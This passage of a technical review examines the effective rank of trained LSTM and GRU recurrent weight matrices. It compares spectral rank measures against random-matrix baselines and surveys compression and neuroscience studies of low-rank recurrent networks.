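# The effective rank of recurrent weights in trained LSTM and GRU networks

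## Recurrent weights in LSTM and GRU networks and why their rank matters

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as speech or text, one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, between steps. The old hidden state affects the new one through a matrix of trained numbers, the recurrent weights $W_h$. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) are the two best-known designs, and for much of the 2010s they were the standard models for speech recognition and language modelling. In a large model, $W_h$ has millions of entries. Its effective rank is, loosely, the number of independent directions in the hidden state that noticeably influence the next step. This number may be far smaller than the number of hidden units.

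### The simple recurrent network

Early models of sequences often laid time out in space, with the first item in the first slot of a long input vector, the second item in the next slot, and so on. This fixed the maximum length in advance, and it made the same pattern look quite different when it began one slot later. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, took another route and added "context units" to the network, which hold an exact copy of the hidden units' values from the previous step. The hidden units then receive the current input together with that copy. Leaving out the constant bias terms, here and below, the update is

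$$h_t = g(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $W_x$ holds the input weights, and $g$ is a function that squashes each number separately into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. With $H$ hidden units, $W_h$ is an $H$ by $H$ matrix. (The links that Elman labels "recurrent" are the copying links, which stay fixed at 1.0. The trainable connections from the context units to the hidden units are what later writers mean by recurrent weights.)

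One of Elman's experiments shows what the recurrent matrix is for. He put the consonants b, d and g in random order and followed each with its own fixed run of vowels, giving "ba", "dii" or "guuu". A network with 20 hidden units had to predict the next letter. Its error was high on the consonants and low on the vowels, but it did correctly predict that some consonant would come once the vowels had run out. This requires the hidden state to contain something like a count of the vowels so far, and that count can reach the next step only through $W_h$, which has just 400 entries in this network.

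### The LSTM

Elman's design replaces the whole hidden state at every step. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with gated networks, which keep the existing content and add to it. The difference affects training because the error signal must pass back through every intervening step to adjust how the network handles the early part of a sequence. In a simple network, that signal usually shrinks towards zero along the way and occasionally explodes.

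An LSTM has a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, alongside the hidden state. PyTorch's *LSTM*, the documentation page for the LSTM layer of a widely used software library, has equations equivalent to these:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_{xi} x_t + W_{hi} h_{t-1})$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_{xf} x_t + W_{hf} h_{t-1})$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_{xg} x_t + W_{hg} h_{t-1})$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_{xo} x_t + W_{ho} h_{t-1})$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
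$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number into the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of each old cell value to keep. The vector $g_t$ is the candidate for new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state enters the hidden state, which the next layer and the next time step receive.

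The recurrent weights appear four times, once in each gate and once in the candidate. In the fifth line, the old cell state passes to the new one through the forget gate alone, without multiplication by $W_h$.

According to Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, the original design had only input and output gates, and the forget gate was added later so that the network could reset its own state. They compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with a single change, in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard design, and the most critical components were the forget gate and the squashing of the cell state before output. Their standard version also has "peephole" connections from the cell state to the gates, with one weight per unit. PyTorch leaves these out, and they don't change the shape of $W_h$.

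Stacking the four recurrent blocks vertically gives a single $4H \times H$ matrix, which is how PyTorch stores them. Papers differ in their notation and terminology. Lu, Sindhwani and Sainath (2016), in *Learning Compact Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper on shrinking speech recognizers, write $U$ for the recurrent weights and call the input weights "feedforward". Winata, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low-Rank Matrix Factorization for LSTM Model Compression*, do write $W_h$, but call it "multiplicative recurrence" and give its shape as $4H \times 4H$. This is presumably a mistake, because a matrix of that shape cannot multiply a hidden state of length $H$.

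### The GRU

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a simpler gated unit for a system that scored English phrases against French ones. It has no separate cell state. In the form of PyTorch's *GRU*, the companion page for that layer, the equations are

$$r_t = \sigma(W_{xr} x_t + W_{hr} h_{t-1})$$
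$$z_t = \sigma(W_{xz} x_t + W_{hz} h_{t-1})$$
$$n_t = \tanh(W_{xn} x_t + r_t \odot (W_{hn} h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

The update gate $z_t$ sets the share of each old hidden value that carries over, and the candidate $n_t$ makes up the rest. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much the old hidden state contributes to the candidate. When $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input. The GRU has three recurrent blocks, so its stacked matrix is $3H$ by $H$. As in the LSTM, the old state has a path to the new one that does not go through $W_h$. In the GRU, this path is the term $z_t \odot h_{t-1}$.

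Published versions of the GRU differ in two ways that can mislead a reader. Chung and colleagues let the update gate multiply the candidate instead of the old state, so a value near 1 means "replace" in their paper and "keep" in Cho's and in PyTorch. Versions also differ on whether the reset gate acts before or after the multiplication by the recurrent block. PyTorch's documentation describes "before" as the original, but the documentation of LibreASR, a speech recognition library, traces both to Cho's paper, with the gate after the multiplication in the first version and before it in the third. Chung and colleagues found in preliminary trials that the two worked equally well. The choice matters a little for rank. If the gate acts after the multiplication, all three blocks act on the same vector $h_{t-1}$, so the stack behaves as one matrix. If it acts before, the candidate block acts on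 an altered copy, and the rank of the stack has a less direct meaning.

### Singular values and exact rank

The singular value decomposition breaks the action of any matrix into three moves: a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch by a different factor along each of a set of perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, all zero or positive. For the recurrent weights this means

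$$W_h h = \sigma_1 (v_1 \cdot h)\, u_1 + \sigma_2 (v_2 \cdot h)\, u_2 + \dots$$

Each term takes the component of the hidden state along an input direction $v_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$, and places the result along an output direction $u_k$. A direction with a tiny singular value contributes almost nothing to the next step.

A network with two hidden units is enough to see it. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

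The vector (1, 1) becomes (1.9, 1.9), and the vector (1, −1) becomes (0.1, −0.1). The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, so the singular values are 1.9 and 0.1. The matrix turns a circle into a very thin ellipse. When the two units rise or fall together, the matrix nearly doubles the change passed to the next step, but when they move in opposite directions, it shrinks the change to a tenth of its size.

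The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. For this $W$ it is 2, the maximum, although one singular value is much larger than the other. The exact rank would be 1 only if the product of the two off-diagonal entries were exactly 1.0, and even a slight change to any one entry would then raise it back to 2.

Larger matrices behave the same way, so the exact rank of trained recurrent weights is almost always full and rarely interesting. Training usually starts from random weights. PyTorch draws each entry uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{H}$ and $1/\sqrt{H}$, and Lu and colleagues drew theirs between −0.02 and 0.02. Such a matrix has full rank with probability one. Cho and colleagues initialized each recurrent matrix with the singular vectors of a random matrix, which makes every singular value equal to 1, as far from low rank as a matrix can be.

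Training then adds corrections to the recurrent weights. In the gradient formula of Greff and colleagues, the correction to a recurrent block is a sum with one term per time step, and each term is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank 1. The correction from a segment of 20 steps, the length that Lu and colleagues used, therefore has rank 20 at most. Adding many such corrections to a random full-rank matrix can make a few singular values very large, but it will practically never make the others exactly zero. Some of the small singular values in a trained matrix may be little more than remnants of the random start. A useful measure therefore has to estimate how many singular values are large enough to matter, and the several ways to set that threshold give different results.

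### Truncation, factorization and what they save

Truncation keeps the $r$ largest singular values of a trained matrix and sets the rest to zero. The result is the rank-$r$ matrix closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Truncating the example above to rank 1 gives a matrix with all four entries equal to 0.95. It maps the hidden state (3, 1) to (3.8, 3.8), while the original maps it to (3.9, 3.7).

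A matrix of rank $r$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns can also be written as the product of an $m \times r$ matrix and an $r \times n$ matrix. Engineers either truncate a trained model and store the two factors, or train the factors from the start, so that the rank can never exceed $r$. The factors have $r(m+n)$ parameters, compared with $mn$ for the full matrix. Cho and colleagues used rank 100 for the input weights of their translation model, which had a vocabulary of 15,000 words and 1,000 hidden units. One block therefore had 1.6 million parameters instead of 15 million.

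As Lu and colleagues point out, the exchange pays only while $r(m+n)$ is below $mn$. For the stacked LSTM matrix the break-even rank is

$$r = \frac{4H \cdot H}{4H + H} = \frac{4H}{5}$$

or 800 for $H = 1{,}000$. The full stack has 4 million parameters, and so do its two factors at rank 800. At rank 100 the factors have 500,000. The break-even rank of a stacked GRU matrix is $3H/4$, and that of a single square block is only $H/2$. A model can thus have plenty of redundancy, say 300 directions out of 1,000 that it could do without, and still offer very little to somebody who only wants a smaller file.

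The choice between the stack and its blocks can also affect the measured rank. If the stack has rank 100, no block in it can have a rank above 100. But four blocks of rank 100 can form a stack of rank 400 if each responds to a different set of directions in the hidden state. A reported rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these matrices the researchers decomposed.

Researchers measure how much a truncation degrades a model by running the truncated model and scoring its errors. Language models are usually scored by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, and the loss on a word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/4 and the next 1/16, its perplexity over the two is 8, the same as for a model that divides its probability equally among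 eight words each time. Speech recognizers are scored by word error rate, which is computed by aligning the model's transcript with a correct one, counting the wrong, missing and surplus words, and dividing by the number of words in the correct transcript. A rise from 10 to 11 per cent is one percentage point in absolute terms but 10 per cent in relative terms, and papers use both conventions.

### Two questions about rank

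Most of the rank measurements on large LSTM and GRU models date from 2016 to 2019, and most were made by people who wanted models that fit on a phone or needed less computation to run. The measurements are also relevant to editing the state, which researchers can do to learn what a hidden state encodes or to steer the model's output. They add a vector to $h_t$ or $c_t$ at some step, let the model continue, and compare the result with an unedited run.

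If large trained models have recurrent weights of low effective rank, researchers have fewer directions in the hidden state to study. Suppose the recurrent weights of an LSTM layer with 1,000 units had an effective rank of 50. Editing the hidden state along any of the other 950 directions would barely change the gates at the next step, though it could still change the current output, since $h_t$ also goes to the layer above. A researcher could then concentrate on the 50 directions and might be able to catalogue them. At an effective rank of 700, the list would be much longer, and finding no effect after trying a few dozen directions would be weak evidence that none exists.

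That rank may also be related to which changes to the hidden state last. An edit that dies out within a step or two cannot steer the rest of a paragraph, while one that lasts may keep distorting the output long after the point of interest. In Elman's network, a connection seems likely because every trace of the past goes through $W_h$. Even there, however, singular values describe only a single step. For example, a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) doubles the length of the vector (0, 1), turning it into (2, 0), and then reduces it to zero at the next step.

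The connection is looser still in gated networks. If $W_h$ is zero, the lowest possible rank, Elman's network loses all memory, but an LSTM still carries its cell state forward through the forget gate, and a GRU still carries its hidden state forward through the update gate. An edit to the LSTM's cell state could then last for hundreds of steps. An edit to its hidden state alone would have no effect on the next step, because the hidden state affects that step only through $W_h$. With ordinary recurrent weights, some of that edit enters the cell state, and how long it lasts then depends largely on the forget gates. So low rank might restrict which hidden-state edits enter the cell state but be a poor guide to how long they last.

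## Measures of effective rank and their values for a random matrix

Researchers use several formulas for effective rank, and these can give 2, 20 or 90 for the same matrix. Under most of them, even a random matrix has an effective rank well below its width. To interpret a reported value, a reader needs both the formula and its value for an untrained matrix of the same shape.

### Definitions

All but one of the measures use only the spectrum, the sorted list of singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$. The squares $\sigma_i^2$ are usually called energies, and their sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix.

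The energy rank is the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up a chosen share of the total. For a share of 90 per cent,

$$k_{90} = \min\Big\{ r : \sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i^2 \ge 0.9 \sum_{i} \sigma_i^2 \Big\}$$

Of these measures, $k_{90}$ is the most closely related to truncation, because truncating a matrix at $k_{90}$ discards at most 10 per cent of its energy. The discarded part can still be 32 per cent as large as the original matrix, because size is the square root of energy. If truncation keeps 99 per cent of the energy, the discarded part is at most 10 per cent as large as the original.

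The stable rank compares the total energy with the largest single energy:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank can be used to compare the average effect of a random change to the hidden state with the largest possible effect. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, wanted recurrent networks that keep playing a video game well when the images change. To study robustness, they consider adding a random vector $e$ of length 1 to the hidden state, which changes the recurrent input at the next step by $W_h e$. The squared length of $W_h e$ is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / H$ on average and $\sigma_1^2$ at most, so the average divided by the maximum is the stable rank divided by $H$. In a layer with 1,000 units and a stable rank of 10, the average squared length is therefore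 1 per cent of the maximum.

Tumma and colleagues also wanted to know over how many directions such a push spreads, and used the speed at which the singular values fall off as a proxy. The participation ratio turns this into a count:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

If many random edits are passed through the matrix, this is roughly the number of directions in which the results vary.

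The entropy-based effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed in 2007, treats the singular values as a probability distribution. In the form used by Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, it is

$$\text{entropy rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Entropy rank is constructed in the same way as perplexity. A spectrum with an entropy rank of 50 is as spread out, by this measure, as 50 equal singular values. The calculation uses unsquared singular values, and squaring them first gives a different, sometimes very different, result.

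If a matrix has $r$ equal singular values and the rest are zero, the stable rank, the participation ratio and the entropy rank are all exactly $r$. They differ only when the nonzero singular values are unequal. Another spectral measure, the trace norm coefficient, comes from work on speech recognition and is computed from the sum of the singular values and the square root of the sum of their squares.

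The task-sufficient rank is the smallest number of singular values that can be kept while performance stays within a stated margin, for example a perplexity at most 1 per cent higher. Measuring it requires running the model. It is the most important measure for anyone who wants to use the truncated model, but it depends not only on the matrix but also on the margin, the test data, how many other matrices are truncated at the same time, and whether the model is trained further afterwards.

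A direction's importance also depends on which hidden states occur. A direction with a large singular value is useless if the hidden state never has a component along it. Andriianov and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters by comparing compression methods on a transformer, although a transformer has no recurrent weights. Plain truncation shrank the model by a factor of 1.43 and raised its validation loss from 3.113 to 3.149. SVD-LLM, which takes into account the vectors that reach each matrix, shrank the model by a factor of 1.42 and raised the loss to 3.133, just over half the increase from plain truncation.

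### One spectrum measured in several ways

A matrix with 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1, has a total energy of $10^2 + 99 \cdot 1^2 = 199$.

The stable rank is $199/100$, or about 2. The participation ratio is $199^2/(10{,}000 + 99)$, or 3.9. The 90 per cent energy rank is 81, because reaching the threshold of 179.1 takes the large singular value, which contributes 100, and 80 of the small ones. The energy rank is 99 at 99 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent. The entropy rank is 88, but it falls to 20 if the singular values are squared first, because squaring raises the large value's share of the total from 9 per cent to 50 per cent.

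Some of the disagreement between reported ranks comes from the measures themselves. For every matrix, the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the entropy rank of the squared singular values, which is at most the entropy rank of the unsquared values. A stable rank of 30 in one paper and an entropy rank of 300 in another may therefore describe very similar matrices. Energy ranks have no fixed place in this order because they depend on the chosen share of the energy.

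All of these numbers are correct. The matrix amplifies strongly in one direction, and an edit along that direction will have the most effect on the next step. The other 99 directions pass on a change at its original size. The task-sufficient rank is close to 100 if the model uses all 99 of them and 1 if it uses none, but the spectrum is the same in both cases.

### The argument for the entropy measure

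Andriianov and colleagues prefer the entropy rank to the stable rank because the entropy rank predicts how far they can truncate a matrix. They trained transformers of 124 to 500 million parameters with a modified form of weight decay, the routine shrinking of weights during training. Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor just below 1. This alone leaves all the spectral measures above unchanged, since they depend only on the ratios between singular values. The modified version subtracts about the same small amount from each singular value, which shrinks the small ones by a larger proportion. In a model with 257 million parameters, it cut the average entropy rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1 per cent.

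When they truncated the matrices, keeping as many singular values as the entropy rank preserved the model's quality, while keeping fewer degraded it sharply. They argue that the stable rank misses this threshold because it can stay near 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest, even if the model actively uses many other directions. The spectrum with one 10 and 99 ones is an example.

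The argument against relying on the stable rank alone seems right. It is much less clear whether the entropy rank marks a threshold in other models. The test used a model whose training had pushed the small singular values down, which makes a clean separation between important and unimportant directions more likely. After ordinary weight decay, the largest model could be compressed by a factor of only 1.14 within a loss budget of 4 per cent, compared with 1.89 after the modified weight decay. The threshold also failed for the word embeddings and the output layer, where truncation to the entropy rank sharply degraded the model.

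Truncating a matrix at its entropy rank also removes fairly little, so it's not too surprising that models survive it. In the example, truncation keeps 88 of 100 directions and 94 per cent of the energy, and in a random square matrix it keeps more than 99 per cent of the energy. Unlike a transformer, an LSTM feeds the output of a weight matrix back into the same matrix at the next step. A small truncation error could therefore build up over a sequence, so the threshold would have to be tested again on recurrent weights.

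Cuttlefish, a 2023 training method that Andriianov and colleagues compare with theirs, uses the stable rank. It trains full matrices until their stable ranks settle, then factorizes each layer at a corresponding rank.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

The singular values of a matrix with independent random entries are far from equal. For large matrices they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) use this law to find the parts of a trained transformer that have moved away from their random initialization.

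Let the matrix have a longer side $n$ and a shorter side $m$, with $c = m/n$, and let the entries have mean zero and variance $1/n$. The density of the singular values is then

$$p(s) = \frac{\sqrt{(s_+^2 - s^2)(s^2 - s_-^2)}}{\pi c\, s}, \qquad s_\pm = 1 \pm \sqrt{c}$$

between $s_-$ and $s_+$, and zero elsewhere. The entries need not be Gaussian. Any independent entries with the same finite variance give the same law, so it covers the uniform random starts of PyTorch and of Lu and colleagues as well. Nor does the scale of the entries matter, because it cancels in every measure. The baseline values that follow are calculations from this formula and not figures reported by the papers cited.

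For a single square block, $c = 1$ and the density becomes $\sqrt{4 - s^2}/\pi$, a quarter of an ellipse that runs from 0 to 2. The average of $s^2$ is 1 and the average of $s^4$ is 2. With $N$ singular values, the total energy is therefore $N$, the largest energy is 4, and

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{N}{4}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{N^2}{2N} = \frac{N}{2}$$

The entropy rank depends on two more averages, that of $s$, which is $8/(3\pi) = 0.849$, and that of $s \ln s$, which is 0.045. The entropy is then $\ln N + \ln 0.849 - 0.045/0.849$, so the entropy rank is about $0.805N$.

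A stacked LSTM matrix has $4H$ rows and $H$ columns, so $c = 1/4$ and the singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5. The smallest is a third of the largest, whereas in a square block it is practically zero. This is because a direction of the hidden state can have almost no effect on one random gate but is very unlikely to have so little effect on all four.

For the energy rank of the stack, write the squared singular values as $5/4 + \cos t$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the largest to $\pi$ at the smallest. The singular values above a given $t$ then hold the share

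$$\text{share of energy} = \frac{t - \sin t \cos t}{\pi}$$

and they make up the fraction

$$\text{fraction of } H = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{5t}{4} - \sin t - \frac{3}{2}\arctan\frac{\tan(t/2)}{3}\right)$$

For a chosen share, the upper equation gives $t$ and the lower one gives the energy rank. Half the energy, for example, corresponds to $t = \pi/2$, and the lower equation then gives 0.31. The results for several shares are:

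| Share of energy (per cent) | 95 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values needed (per cent of $H$) | 86 | 76 | 61 | 49 | 39 | 31 | 23 |

An untrained LSTM has half of its recurrent energy in less than a third of its directions. The cumulative energy curve of a random matrix also climbs steeply at first and then levels off, so this shape alone is not evidence of learned low-rank structure. The published spectra of trained speech models need to be compared with those of random matrices too.

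The next table compares the earlier example with random matrices of the same width. Because the width is 100, the two random columns also give the values as percentages of $H$ for any large layer.

| Measure | One 10 and 99 ones | Random, 100 × 100 | Random, 400 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 25 | 44 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 50 | 80 |
| Entropy rank, squared values | 20 | 61 | 88 |
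| Entropy rank, plain values | 88 | 81 | 97 |
| 90 per cent energy rank | 81 | 51 | 76 |
| 99 per cent energy rank | 99 | 77 | 97 |

The example has a much lower rank than a random square matrix on the top three measures and a higher rank on the other three. The statement that a matrix has "lower rank than a random one" is therefore incomplete without the name of the measure.

### Stacked, separate and averaged gates

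The two random columns also show how much the treatment of the gates matters. For an untrained LSTM, computing the 90 per cent energy rank of each gate separately and averaging the four results gives 51 per cent of $H$, while stacking the same four blocks gives 76 per cent. The stable rank likewise rises from 25 to 44 per cent. A stacked GRU, with three blocks, lies in between, with a stable rank of 40 per cent of $H$ and a participation ratio of 75 per cent. A stacked value from one paper can therefore be half as large again as a per-gate value from another, even if the networks do not differ.

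Averages across layers also hide the variation between them. Andriianov and colleagues report a single mean over all the matrices they measured, weighted by each matrix's smaller dimension, but the effective ranks varied so much between layers that they truncated each matrix at its own effective rank.

In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs and GRUs to track an angle from a stream of velocities, and computed the 99 per cent energy rank of the joined gate matrices. With 256 hidden units, the rank was 244 for the LSTM and between 240 and 241 for the GRU, and it grew in proportion to the number of units. They took this to mean that gated networks use nearly all the dimensions available to them, but they overlooked the random baseline.

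But their networks started from Gaussian weights, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 247 for a random LSTM stack of this size and 244 for a random GRU stack. The trained values are only just below these. They also don't rule out a strong low-rank component, because at such a high threshold the energy rank mostly counts the random part of the matrix. Suppose that training had put 30 per cent of the energy into five equally strong directions of the LSTM stack and left the rest random. The 99 per cent energy rank would then include those five directions and enough of the other 251 to hold 98.6 per cent of the random energy, which is about 239. The total is 244, the same as in the trained LSTM. The stable rank of this matrix would be only 17, compared with 114 for a fully random stack.

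Gu and colleagues also checked each gate separately and found ranks similar in magnitude to those of the stacked gates. For random gates, the law predicts a visible gap, with a rank of 197 for a single gate and 247 for the stack.

### The starting weights and the shuffled baseline

The Marchenko–Pastur values are the right comparison only for a network that started from independent random entries. Cho and colleagues started from orthogonal matrices, in which all singular values are equal. A stack of four orthogonal blocks also has equal singular values, so its stable rank, participation ratio and entropy rank are all $H$, and its 90 per cent energy rank is $0.9H$. A stable rank of $H/4$ in a single trained gate is therefore no change from a Gaussian start but a large change from an orthogonal one. Tumma and colleagues used both kinds of start and then kept only the largest $r$ singular values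 before training. These $r$ values are equal after an orthogonal start, but unequal after a random one, which makes the stable rank less than $r$.

The choice of optimizer can also affect the entropy rank. Andriianov and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP, which take the matrix structure of the weights into account, produced higher entropy ranks than the other optimizers they tried with the same ordinary weight decay.

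Trained gates often differ in size, and this alone lowers the rank of a stack. If the entries of gate $g$ are random with variance $v_g$, the participation ratio of the stack is

$$\frac{H}{1 + \sum_g v_g^2 \big/ \left(\sum_g v_g\right)^2}$$

With four equal gates, the participation ratio is $0.8H$, as before. If the weights of one gate are three times as large as those of the others, the variances are in the ratio 9:1:1:1 and the participation ratio drops to $0.63H$. In the extreme case, one gate supplies nearly all of the energy, and the stack behaves like a single square block, with a ratio of $0.5H$. A researcher who compares such a stack with the standard baseline might report low-rank structure when training has only made one gate's weights larger.

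A fairer baseline is to shuffle the trained entries at random within each gate, stack the shuffled gates, and compute the same measure, preferably for several shuffles. Each gate keeps its overall size and its exact collection of weights, including any very large ones, but loses their arrangement in rows and columns. If the trained stack has a clearly lower effective rank than its shuffled copies, the arrangement is responsible.

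Shuffling also preserves the average of the entries, which can strongly affect the effective rank. The network that Gu and colleagues propose in place of LSTMs and GRUs has only positive recurrent weights, and its 99 per cent energy rank was 35 to 38 with 256 units. They attribute the low value to divisive normalization, which divides the activity of each unit by a pooled signal. When they replaced the division with subtraction, the rank was still only 51 to 52, so the division cannot explain most of the gap to the LSTM's 244. Positive weights may explain part of it. Random entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5, which alone puts about 75 per cent of the energy into one direction. The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes an average of zero, so it is the wrong baseline for such a matrix.

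If a few hidden units have large outgoing weights to all the gates, shuffling the whole matrix spreads those weights over all columns, so the trained matrix will have a lower effective rank than the shuffled one. This difference is a real result of training, but a fairly simple one. A researcher looking for subtler patterns might prefer to shuffle within each column, which keeps the large weights in their original columns.

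### Why small singular values may still matter

All the spectral measures count a direction less when its singular value is small, which Staats and colleagues found can be misleading. They studied three transformers released between 2018 and 2024 rather than recurrent networks, but some of their evidence is relevant to the shape of the LSTM matrix.

An experiment on Pythia, a language model with 410 million parameters, divided the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size and measured the rise in perplexity when one group was set to zero in all matrices of the same type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, as expected. But in the matrices that expand and then compress the signal inside each layer, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. These matrices also had some singular values below the range of the Marchenko–Pastur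 law.

Their explanation depends on the shape of the matrix. A random square matrix has many singular values near zero, and most of the corresponding directions stay negligible during training. In a rectangular matrix, all singular values start well above zero, so training can lower one to suppress its direction relative to the others. A small singular value may therefore result from training. The expanding matrices in BERT, another of the three models, have 3,072 rows and 768 columns, the same four-to-one shape as a stacked LSTM matrix. By this reasoning, the stacked LSTM matrix could also hold information in its small singular values, though this is an untested guess.

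The timing of the removal also mattered. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. A task-sufficient rank measured without retraining can therefore be much higher than one measured with retraining.

Removing the part of a weight matrix that looks random can harm a trained network. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, which reached 53.5 and 46 per cent accuracy respectively. They then removed singular values from those two layers until 80 per cent of the total was gone. The normal network still reached 50 per cent accuracy, but the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing. Its later layers had adapted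 to the particular random weights in the frozen layers, and so depended on those weights even though they contained nothing learned. The gates of an LSTM could rely on the random remainder of $W_h$ in the same way.

In an LSTM, small effects can also accumulate. If a forget gate stays at 0.99, adding 0.01 to the cell state at each step builds it up to 1 over several hundred steps. A direction of the hidden state that barely affects the next step could therefore have a large effect later if the hidden state keeps pointing in that direction.

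## The low-rank picture from small networks trained on single tasks

Much of the case for low-rank recurrent weights comes from neuroscience, where researchers train networks of a few hundred units on simplified laboratory tasks, such as comparing two signals or keeping track of a location. They then analyze the trained networks to see how a brain might do the same thing. Most of these networks have no gates and, like Elman's network, carry all their memory through $W_h$, so the results apply only partly to LSTMs and GRUs.

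### Low-rank weights, low-rank changes and low-dimensional activity

This literature contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the trained recurrent weights have a low effective rank. The second is that training changes the weights by a low-rank matrix, regardless of their initial values. The third is that the hidden states that occur during the task vary mostly along a few directions. Researchers usually check the third claim with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the recorded states vary along them.

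Low-rank weights produce low-dimensional activity if the network has few inputs, but the other two claims can both be true of a network whose weights have full rank. For example, if each unit keeps half of its previous value and we ignore the squashing function, $W_h$ is half the identity matrix. All its singular values are 0.5, and its stable rank is $H$, the maximum. If every input arrives along the same direction, the state stays on that line, so the activity is one-dimensional. Adding an outer product (a column times a row) changes the weights by a matrix of rank 1, the lowest possible, but at least $H-2$ of the singular values are still 0.5.

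Low-dimensional activity is the least informative of the three for anyone who edits hidden states. In the example, an edit along any of the $H-1$ directions that normal activity never uses still reaches the next step at half its size.

### A theory of random weights plus a few outer products

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out what low-rank structure does when somebody builds it into a network on purpose. Their network runs in continuous time. With one outer product, it follows

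$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W_{ij} \tanh(x_j) + u\,q_i, \qquad W_{ij} = g\chi_{ij} + \frac{m_i n_j}{H}$$

where $x_i$ is the total input to unit $i$ and $\tanh(x_i)$ is its activity. The outside world supplies a fixed pattern $q$ with a strength $u$ that can vary over time. The entries $\chi_{ij}$ are random with mean zero and variance $1/H$, so $g$ sets the strength of the random part.

The argument is shortest without the random part. If $g = 0$, the recurrent input to unit $i$ is

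$$m_i \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{H}\sum_j n_j \tanh(x_j)$$

Every unit receives the same number $\kappa$, scaled by its own $m_i$. All input therefore arrives along $m$ or along $q$, and any part of the state that lies outside these two directions decays exponentially. What remains is $x = k\,m + v\,q$, with

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = -k + \frac{1}{H}\sum_j n_j \tanh(k m_j + v q_j), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -v + u$$

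The variable $v$ is only a smoothed copy of the input, so a network of any size has one internal variable, $k$. With $r$ outer products, it would have $r$ internal variables.

The equation for $k$ also gives a condition for memory. With no input and small $k$, $\tanh(x)$ is close to $x$, so $k$ changes at the rate $(m \cdot n/H - 1)\,k$. The activity dies away if the overlap $m \cdot n/H$ is below 1. Above 1, it grows until $\tanh$ levels off, which gives two stable states of opposite sign, enough to store one yes-or-no fact. The singular value of the outer product, $|m||n|/H$, can be very large even when the overlap is zero, as in the earlier example of a matrix that doubles a vector at one step and reduces it to zero at the next.

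With a random part, the result holds on average for large networks. In a simulation with 3,500 units, the two leading principal components of the averaged response lay in the plane of $m$ and $q$, but the activity also spread into other directions, spreading further as $g$ increased. In a purely random network, activity dies out for $g$ below 1 and fluctuates chaotically for $g$ above 1. When the random and structured parts have similar strength, the network can keep its one-dimensional organization while individual units fluctuate chaotically around it.

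Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed weights for four tasks, and two outer products were enough even for a task in which a context cue determines which of two signals matters. They also note that several older methods of setting weights have the same form. For example, a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, adds one outer product for every item it stores. This work shows what low-rank structure can do, but not whether ordinary training produces it. It also assumes that the structured part of the weights is unrelated to the random part.

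### What training changes

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks of 256 units without any limit on rank. They used three tasks:

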